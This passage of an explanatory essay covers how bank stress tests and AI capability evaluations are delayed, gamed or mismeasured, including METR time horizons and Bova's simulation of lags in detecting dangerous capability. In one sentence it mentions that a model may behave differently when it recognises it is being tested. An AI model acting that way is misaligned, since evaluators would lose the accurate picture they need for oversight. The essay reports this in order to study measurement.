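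That reduction was only about 0.2 per cent of the banks' total assets but nearly 5 per cent of their capital. The adverse scenario removed another 22 per cent of capital. Twenty-five banks fell short, by a combined €24.6 billion. Twelve of them had already raised enough during 2014 to cover their shortfalls, which left the other 13 to raise €9.5 billion.

Unlike the 2010 and 2011 tests, the review corrected the starting point, but only for a single date. Monte dei Paschi di Siena in Italy had the largest remaining gap, at €2.1 billion, and raised new capital in 2015. It had the worst result in the 2016 European test, and the Italian state took control of it in 2017.

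### The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before 2009, only one stress test in the United States determined capital requirements. It applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. From 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a published model to calculate the capital they needed to survive ten years of falling house prices and large changes in interest rates. Both companies still met the regulator's requirements in the spring of 2008. The government took control of them that September and eventually put in about $190 billion.

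Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) studied the part of the model that predicted losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two faults. The regulator never updated the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. Each fault made the predicted losses much too small.

The faults also made each other worse. Suppose two people each buy a house for 100, one borrowing 80 and the other 95. If prices fall by 10 per cent, the first can sell for 90 and repay the loan, but the second can't. If prices fall by 25 per cent, neither can. A model based on borrowers of the first kind will miss most of the defaults when lenders start accepting the second kind, and a mild scenario won't include a price fall large enough to get even the first kind into trouble.

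### Choosing the scenario

Inspectors can check a starting balance sheet against loan files, and analysts can compare loss models with past recessions. Nobody can check a scenario this way, and it has no probability attached, so a bank that keeps a 9 per cent capital ratio in one imagined recession may still be quite likely to fail in some other way.

Events have often departed from the scenarios. US unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, compared with 8.9 per cent in that year's adverse scenario, although the 2010 rate was lower than the scenario's. The ECB's 2014 test did not include deflation, but euro area consumer prices were falling by that December.

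The Fed bases its scenario on past American recessions, when interest rates usually fell. In the 2026 test, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds falls by 1.8 percentage points. After such a fall, the 1.5 per cent bond from the accounting example, which was worth 76 at market rates of 4.5 per cent, would be worth 90. If rates rose by 1.8 points instead, it would be worth 65. The bank in that example reported capital of 10, and it would be better off by nearly that much if rates fell than if they rose.

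Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after interest rates had risen. It was not due to take its first Fed stress test until 2024. In the recession scenario that the Fed published in February 2023, rates fell, so taking that test would have made the bank's bonds look better.

The Fed adjusts the severity of its scenario to the state of the economy. Unemployment in the scenario must peak at 10 per cent or more, so it rises by at least 6 points when current unemployment is 4 per cent but may rise by only 3 when it is 7. This partly offsets the tendency of borrowers to look safest at the end of a boom, but it doesn't help if the next crisis differs in kind from the scenario. Barr describes extra scenarios that the Fed ran without affecting capital requirements, including a recession with high inflation and, separately, the failure of large non-bank financial firms. Running several scenarios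 seems more useful than making the usual recession more severe, because a deeper recession with lower interest rates would increase the gains on a bank's bonds.

### The results of June 2026

The Federal Reserve tested 32 banks in 2026 and projected nearly $708 billion in losses. It projected that their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent, then recover to 12.7 per cent by the end of the nine quarters. This 1.6-percentage-point fall was smaller than in other recent tests, but the scenario and the group of banks had changed since 2025, when 22 banks took part.

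| Change in the scenario | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP, peak to trough | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield (percentage points) | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |

Loan losses were higher in 2026, partly because lending had grown by about 10 per cent during 2025 and partly because commercial property did worse in the scenario. Interest rates fell less, so banks gained less on their bonds. Higher projected interest income more than made up for this. Some of that income came from higher rates in the scenario, and some came from the models, which project more income under stress for banks that have recently earned more.

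The income models matter as much as the loss models. The ratio ended almost where it began, so income and other gains must have replaced nearly all of the $708 billion. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, equates one percentage point of the ratio with about $115 billion. If the banks earned $70 billion less than projected, about a tenth of the amount they needed to replace, the final ratio would be roughly 0.6 points lower before tax, but still far above the minimum.

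The 2026 results did not change any bank's capital requirement because the Fed had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the delay would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in the models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze the buffers at "outdated levels" when newer information about the banks' risks was available. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* reports that dividends and share buybacks at the large banks passed the record set in 2019 later in the year.

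### Should banks know the models in advance?

Banking trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should not set capital requirements with models and scenarios the public had no chance to comment on. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish both. It released its models' equations and coefficients with the proposal, and approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The trade groups dropped their case on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

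The Fed now has to invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. Banking Dive reports that some critics of the 2025 proposal saw the greater certainty for banks as a fault. Senator Elizabeth Warren said, "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

Disclosing the Fed's stress test models has substantial benefits. A bank can plan better if it knows how a new line of business will affect its capital requirement. Academics and analysts can find mistakes in the models, and investors can judge the results better if they know how the Fed reached them. A hidden model can be wrong for years without anyone outside the Fed noticing, and an error can force a bank to hold too much capital as easily as too little.

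The case against disclosing the stress-test models is that banks will choose assets on which the models underestimate losses. Suppose a bank moves 20 units of lending from a type of loan on which the model correctly projects a loss of 8 per cent to a type on which it projects 4 per cent but the true figure is 9. Projected losses fall by 0.8 units and true losses rise by 0.2, so the bank looks safer in the test although it has become riskier. If many banks do the same, they will also hold the same assets when those assets fail.

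Banks have already tailored their portfolios to the stress tests with much less information. In the late 2010s, some bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. These hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Barr says the hedges offered little real protection because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive as a recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

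Under the 2025 proposal, the test would use balance sheets from 30 September, and the Fed would publish its proposed scenarios by 15 October, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). A bank could therefore no longer tailor its starting balance sheet to that year's scenario. It would still know the models all year, and more detailed published guidelines would make the scenario easier to guess. The earlier date would also mean that the balance sheets were about nine months old when the results came out in June, compared with about six months now.

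Barr also expects comments to make the models more lenient, because banks will object only to projections that are too harsh. The changes proposed in 2025 to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by roughly one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to the income model to offset most of that increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new income model would rely on banking industry estimates, which banks have reason to make too optimistic.

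He cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a warning of what happens when a test becomes a fixed formula. The comparison is partly fair, but their regulator left its model unchanged for years, while the Fed can still revise its own. The Fed must ask for comments before making a material change, which the proposal defined as one that moves any bank's result by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1. Whether the Fed will keep revising its models under this requirement matters more than whether banks can read them.

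Nobody has a good estimate of how much tailoring will follow. According to Barr, the Fed's proposal acknowledged that tailoring would increase but did not try to quantify the increase. Supervisors could look for tailoring by checking whether banks expand fastest in assets for which the Fed's models project much smaller losses than the banks' own models do.

The second of the final rules averages each bank's last two results when setting its buffer, starting in 2028. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects the changes together to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about 50 per cent, with no material effect on their total. Averaging alone could do that. If *x* is the result in a given year, the change in the average from one year to the next is

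$$\frac{x_t + x_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{x_t - x_{t-2}}{2}.$$

If a bank's stress test results vary independently around a stable level, their two-year average typically changes half as much from year to year as the single-year result. But averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If the bank's projected fall in capital rises from 3 percentage points to 5 and stays there, a buffer based on the average reflects a fall of only 4 points in the first year. A filter with a low gain lags behind a growing epidemic for the same reason.

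Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, would prefer that the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements and raise the fixed requirements to make up the difference. The Fed could then keep its models private and change them whenever it found a new risk. Banks would have less to gain from tailoring their portfolios to the test, but each bank's requirement would depend less on the risks it takes. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called his approach poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

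## Correcting delayed and incomplete measurements of AI capability

The hidden state here is the capability of the best AI systems that exist today, including those that only the developers' own staff have used. A bank supervisor can demand to see a bank's loan files, but outsiders assessing these systems depend on what the developers choose to show them, and often learn the results months later.

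### From training to publication

Each stage of developing and studying a model adds a delay. A developer trains the model, lets its staff use it, tests it and usually releases it. Outside evaluators may test it before or after release, and academics publish studies of it even later.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and posted the result on 8 May. The time horizons of the best models have recently doubled about every four months (122 days). If the test took place in mid-March, the delay was 54 days, and at that rate the best horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^(54/122), or about 1.4, in the meantime.

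Other delays were longer. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that opinion on 5 November. The same day, the public learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had finished in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

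| What happened | When | Published | Delay in weeks | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tested early Mythos Preview | March | 8 May | about 8 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic had the models METR reviewed | 15 July | 5 November | 16 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic finished training the first unreleased model | July | 5 November | 14–18 | 1.7–2.1 times |

The last column assumes a four-month doubling time throughout.

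### Older models in academic papers

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic studies trail the best available ones. They searched a database of scholarly papers for work on large language models published between January 2022 and 1 April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 met their criteria as evaluations of such models. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the tested model's score from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

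The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. This is larger than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a major version apart. Epoch puts recent progress at about 14 points a year, so the median gap is about nine months of progress.

That figure depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full gave a date. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. If the estimated dates for the other papers were on average six months too late, that alone would explain the difference between three months and nine. Researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful to use a new model. The evidence that papers test weaker models is much stronger than the evidence for a gap of nine months.

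Part of the gap comes from researchers' choice of model rather than delay. Some tested a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the stronger GPT-4o was already available. But the gap leaves out unreleased models and the time between testing and publication. If a paper appears a year after its tests, the frontier (the best models of the day) has moved another 14 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, and they stress that a result is not necessarily less accurate because the tested model was further behind the frontier. A newer model might fail the same medical questions. Readers therefore can't use the gap between the tested model and the frontier to correct a paper's result, but the gap is a reason to doubt a general claim based on one old model. They estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole.

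### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out what an AI system can do in a test. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed if it can run code and check its work. Gringras and Salahshoor note that, in earlier work by METR, differences in elicitation mattered more than differences between model versions for some tasks. Yet when they examined full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2 per cent stated whether the reasoning was switched on.

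Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses compound. If a test gets nine settings slightly wrong and each one preserves 95 per cent of the model's performance, the test captures 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, of what the model can do. At 90 per cent each, it captures 39 per cent. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but in practice good tools can partly make up for a poor prompt.

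Outsiders may spend much less on a test than developers spend on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of coding agents in October at $2,400 at list prices, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the human time for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* the model's horizon and *p* its chance of success, then

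$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}.$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon to locate it. But only five of the 228 tasks in its set took people 16 hours or more, so METR gave Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and considers higher values unreliable. If a model solved three of those five tasks, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate would run from 15 to 95 per cent. A second model with the same result might be no better than the first, or several times better.

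METR has since added harder tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks extend the range that the test can measure, but they also measure a different skill. If a model does worse on the longer tasks, it may be because they are long or because they require judgement.

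### Revised and disputed scores

Published horizons are also revised, as GDP figures are, so comparisons need the right data vintage. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. With a four-month doubling time, a 20 per cent reduction equals nearly six weeks of progress. In June METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

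The human times are uncertain too. METR takes the average time of the people who completed a task and treats it as exact, even if only a few people tried. For tasks that nobody completed, it uses an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of progress. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

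The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that halves every horizon does not change it, just as constant under-reporting does not change the measured doubling time of an epidemic. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had done so without more of its data.

### Bova's simulation of detection lags

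A shortage of hard tasks can also make evaluators slow to notice that AI systems have become dangerous. Bova (2025) simulated this delay in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*. In the simulation, AI systems' time horizons double every seven months, following METR's earlier trend, and evaluators test the systems every three months from 2025 to 2030.

Difficulty *x* is the base-2 logarithm of the seconds a person needs, so one extra unit means a task twice as long. From METR's data, Bova estimated that a task twice as long also costs about twice as much to run. In a full evaluation, tasks range from difficulty *b*, where the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, to *u*, where it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. With *r* tasks for each unit of difficulty and a cost of 2^x per task, the total cost is

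$$C = r\int_b^u 2^x\,dx = \frac{r}{\ln 2}\left(2^u - 2^b\right).$$

If the budget *R* is smaller than *C*, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. The new upper limit is

$$u_{\text{new}} = \log_2\!\left(\frac{R\ln 2}{r} + 2^b\right).$$

Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour, and a full evaluation covers tasks from 7.5 minutes to 8 hours. Half the full budget is enough for tasks of up to about 4 hours, but a tenth is enough only for tasks of up to 55 minutes, which are all shorter than the system's horizon.

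Bova then compared two ways of deciding whether a system had crossed a danger threshold, which he set at a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds (291 hours). One is METR's logistic curve. The other, which represents common practice, adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty and gives harder levels more weight.

The weighted score falls when hard tasks disappear, even if the system is unchanged. Suppose a system at the danger threshold succeeds on 90, 70, 40 and 20 per cent of tasks at levels 1 to 4, and each level's weight is its number. Its score is 0.9 + 1.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4.3, so evaluators raise the alarm when a system scores 4.3 or more. Without level 4, the same system scores 3.5 and evaluators miss the danger. Without levels 3 and 4, even a perfect system scores only 3.

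In Bova's simulation, the tasks get harder as the systems improve, so a smaller test can still detect the danger later. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late, and the more the budget was cut, the more often it missed the crossing entirely. The logistic method showed no such lag, even with large budget cuts. Bova measured the lag as the median delay among runs that eventually detected the crossing, which excludes the runs that never did.

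### Long tasks in 2026

METR already uses the logistic method but still could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Bova's simulated systems follow exactly the kind of curve the method assumes, so their results on easy tasks are enough to predict their results on hard ones. Real models may not follow such a curve so closely. Bova found that the slope β varied considerably between models in METR's data, but used the average for all of them.

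Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 4 hours and a model solves 90 per cent of them. Its horizon is then 4 × 2^(ln 9/β) hours, which depends heavily on the slope β.

| Slope β | Estimated horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 18 |

Data from shorter tasks can help estimate β, but cannot show whether the slope stays the same beyond 4 hours. Bova's danger threshold of 291 hours is more than four doublings above METR's 16-hour limit. His finding of no lag therefore does not apply to a test with almost no tasks near the threshold.

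More money for running models would not solve this quickly, because somebody first has to write the long tasks and measure how long people take to do them. Bova counts only the cost of running the models, and he suggests adding research time and staff budgets. His advice to record the difficulty of every task still seems right, since a plain percentage is even harder to interpret when the hard tasks are missing.

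### Dated records and repeat tests

To correct for delays, outsiders need to know when each model finished training, when staff began using it, when evaluators tested it and when the results came out. They could then estimate the distribution of delays and use a range from it instead of a guess.

The reporting triangle would work less well for AI capability than for hospital admissions, because there are few frontier models and a company can decide to keep one secret for longer. Anthropic's three unreleased models all entered the public record on the same day, much like a laboratory's backlog. The models that remain secret are also missing from any list of past delays, which makes the average delay look too short. Fixed reporting dates would help by making the delay depend less on a company's choice. OpenAI argues that AI developers should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding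 up their research.

Missing models can also change the apparent trend. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9 times because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Correcting for weak elicitation requires testing the same model repeatedly on the same tasks. If earlier models' horizons were on average 1.5 times as long when evaluators retested them six months later with better tools, a new model that scores 10 hours in its first week would have a corrected horizon of 15 hours. This method applies the chain ladder to test scores. It assumes that new models benefit from better tools as much as old ones did, and it requires developers to keep old models available. Bova also calls for measuring how the error from weak elicitation changes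 with research time.

### A capability index with margins of error

An index can combine tests of different difficulty, so that progress remains visible after models have mastered the easier ones. A common approach treats capability as a hidden state, much as a factor model does for the economy. If θ is a model's capability, b the difficulty of a test and a how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, the expected score is

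$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The analyst estimates all three from a table of models and tests in which many cells are empty. The result should come with a margin of error, which grows when a model has taken few tests or solved nearly everything. A perfect score sets a lower limit on θ but no upper limit.

The units of capability scores are a further problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has a scale on which each extra point represents the same amount of improvement. Suppose the best model scores 140, 150 and 170 in successive years. The yearly gain seems to double, from 10 points to 20, but relabelling the scores 1, 2 and 3 keeps the same ranking and makes the two gains equal.

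Index points are easier to interpret when converted into task lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's trend. But both measures depend largely on tasks that a computer can mark.

### Compute and perplexity as early signals

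The computing power used to train a model could give an early signal of its capability, since a developer has to assemble it before there is a model to test. This signal is reliable only if the relation between compute and capability is stable. Suppose training compute triples every year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, so that effective compute grows ninefold a year. If the methods start improving sixfold a year instead, effective compute grows eighteenfold, but an outsider who counts only chips still sees compute tripling.

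Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. METR found an acceleration there and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, so someone tracking only compute would have had no warning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing developers by perplexity, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it gives the correct piece a probability *p*ₖ at each of *N* positions, then

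$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln p_k.$$

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better. Developers can measure perplexity before the later stages of training, and it falls with better methods as well as with more compute.

But perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came out almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from post-training. Companies also split text into tokens differently and use different data, so their figures are comparable only if they agree on a common test.

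### Access to internal models

Evaluators with internal access to a company avoid much of the delay in measuring its models. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a report published in May 2026. Such access can also reveal errors in a company's own figures, as an asset quality review can at a bank.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published the same month, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's argument inadequate, partly because the argument relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer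 as a negative one. METR asked for better surveys and for leading indicators of progress. By the time the review came out, METR had tested Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6.

For its next study, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw internal test scores, training data and surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

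The study also showed that a convenient indicator can mislead. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because the answers took little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's. In July, Kwa (2026) had used a different indicator, the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic staff added each day. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he inferred that researchers' output had more than doubled, but others at METR disagreed.

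Readers can't check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy, which makes it far less independent than bank examiners. METR takes no money from the companies, but one of the study's contributors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work.

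A useful right of access would let evaluators choose what to test and publish their main figures on a fixed date. A company could still keep its training methods secret, just as a supervisor can publish a bank's capital shortfall without naming its borrowers.

### Is progress on trend?

OpenAI's data support the view that progress is steady and that outsiders can follow it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index, close to Epoch's figure of 14.

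The acceleration at Anthropic may be compatible with this. If a company's models used to gain 8 points a year and now gain 15, they are improving 1.9 times as fast, but only at about the same rate as models in general. METR itself warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, and Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

Naam also argues that benchmark tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that the tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, whereas projections from benchmarks put the figure at many hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

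A lower level of capability does not necessarily mean slower growth. From March to October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve fitted to the two figures for each month puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled roughly every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the March horizon is shorter than any task in either group. Naam finds that the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If staff now delegate harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

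The public evidence therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the doubling time on tasks that a computer can mark. It is much less informative about whether progress has sped up since late 2025, because the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from models that outsiders have not tested. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures but cautions that the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics.

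METR's range of 1.3 to 3 leaves the present level very uncertain. If horizons had previously doubled every seven months, a year at 1.3 times that pace would multiply them by about 5, and a year at 3 times that pace by about 35. Anyone who claims that capability is on trend today assumes unreleased models lie on the same line as the released ones.

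## Measuring how widely AI is used, from surveys and usage records

Outsiders can use surveys and payment records to find out how many people and firms use AI, without access to unreleased models. But estimates of the share of American firms using AI in October 2026 ranged from about 25 to 57 per cent, because the sources cover different firms and define use differently.

### Who does the counting

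The US Census Bureau runs the survey of firms that comes closest to a random sample. Each year it draws about 1.2 million businesses with employees and contacts a sixth of them every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Answering is voluntary. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses responded per round, or one in ten of those contacted, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

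The bureau weights answers by state, industry and size, but its top size class starts at 20 employees. If firms with 1,000 employees answer less often than firms with 30, the weights will not correct for the difference. The survey also leaves out farms, government and self-employed people without staff.

Every quarter, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask 5,000 to 6,000 people about generative AI, which lets them count workers who use it without telling their employer. In November 2025, 41 per cent of workers used it for their jobs, 35 per cent had done so in the previous week and 12 per cent had used it daily. A Federal Reserve survey released in May found a much lower figure, 25 per cent in the previous month, according to FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor*. The one-month limit can't explain the gap, since the economists found more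 use in a single week. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of people.

Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for more than 85,000 American businesses, counts a customer as an AI user in each month that it pays for an AI product. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, published the October figures on 11 November. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that Ramp's figures miss free tools and AI built into other software. The post also describes the figures as covering "all businesses", but they cover only Ramp's customers. If firms that choose Ramp are also keener on AI, the figures are a biased estimate for all businesses, and Meng's identity shows that a sample of 85,000 does not remove that bias.

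Developers have the most detailed records, but only of their own products. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, published in September 2025, used software to classify messages so that no researcher had to read them. It found that about 73 per cent were unrelated to work, though it left out company accounts. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task. In its first report, in February 2025, about 37 per cent concerned computing and mathematics. A task's share of conversations can differ greatly from the share of users who do it. If a programmer has 49 conversations about programming and a teacher has one about teaching, programming makes up 98 per cent of the conversations, but only half of the users are programmers.

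The table gives recent figures. The Census figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and OpenAI's user count comes from Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Out of | Reading | How soon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in two weeks | US businesses with employees | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 | About 18 days after the period | Kent Applied |
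| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | US workers | 41%, November 2025 | Quarterly survey | Allen |
| Firms that paid for AI in a month | Ramp's customers | 56.8%, October 2026 | 11 days after the month | Kharazian |
| OpenAI's weekly users | No fixed population | 1.2 billion, late 2026 | When OpenAI chooses | Freedom Bunker |

### How the question changes the answer

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent said yes. In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and 17.3 per cent said yes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses the old question had missed, such as marketing and administration. By late July 2026, 22 per cent were saying yes to the new question.

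Nobody can say exactly how much of the jump came from the new wording, because the 2025 government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks. As a result, the last answers to the old wording and the first answers to the new wording describe periods about eight weeks apart. The old figure had grown by 68 per cent in a year, and at that pace eight weeks would add less than one percentage point, so the change in wording explains most of the jump.

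Multiplying the old series by 1.8 would not make it comparable with the new one, because by Allen's figures, changing the question raised reported use by 47 per cent in professional services but by 159 per cent in manufacturing. The bureau could have measured the effect in every industry by asking half of each panel the old question for a few months.

The U.S. Census Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new version, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" and gives different examples. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* compares the answers.

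| Answer | Last round with "AI" | First round with "SI" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

With about 20,000 responses, the small fall in "yes" could easily be due to chance. The rise in "do not know" is too large to be due to chance, but the name and the examples changed together, so either could have caused it. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. Whether estimated use rose or fell therefore depends on how an analyst treats the firms that answered "do not know".

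Estimates of AI use also depend on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by employment. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 per cent of American firms but employ more than half of the workers, and they use AI more than smaller firms do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special Census supplement from the winter of 2025/26, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

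A November 2025 survey of executives, also weighted by employment, put AI use at 78 per cent. Allen thinks that differences in sampling and units probably explain most of the gap with the Census figure, but weighting the Census answers the same way narrows it by only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The executives chose from a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, which may have reminded them of uses that a general question would miss. Only 54 per cent, again weighted by employment, reported using large language models.

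### Users, firms, tokens and revenue

A firm's spending on AI can rise because it uses more or because the price goes up. For a group of firms,

$$\text{spending} = \text{paying firms} \times \text{tokens per firm} \times \text{price per token},$$

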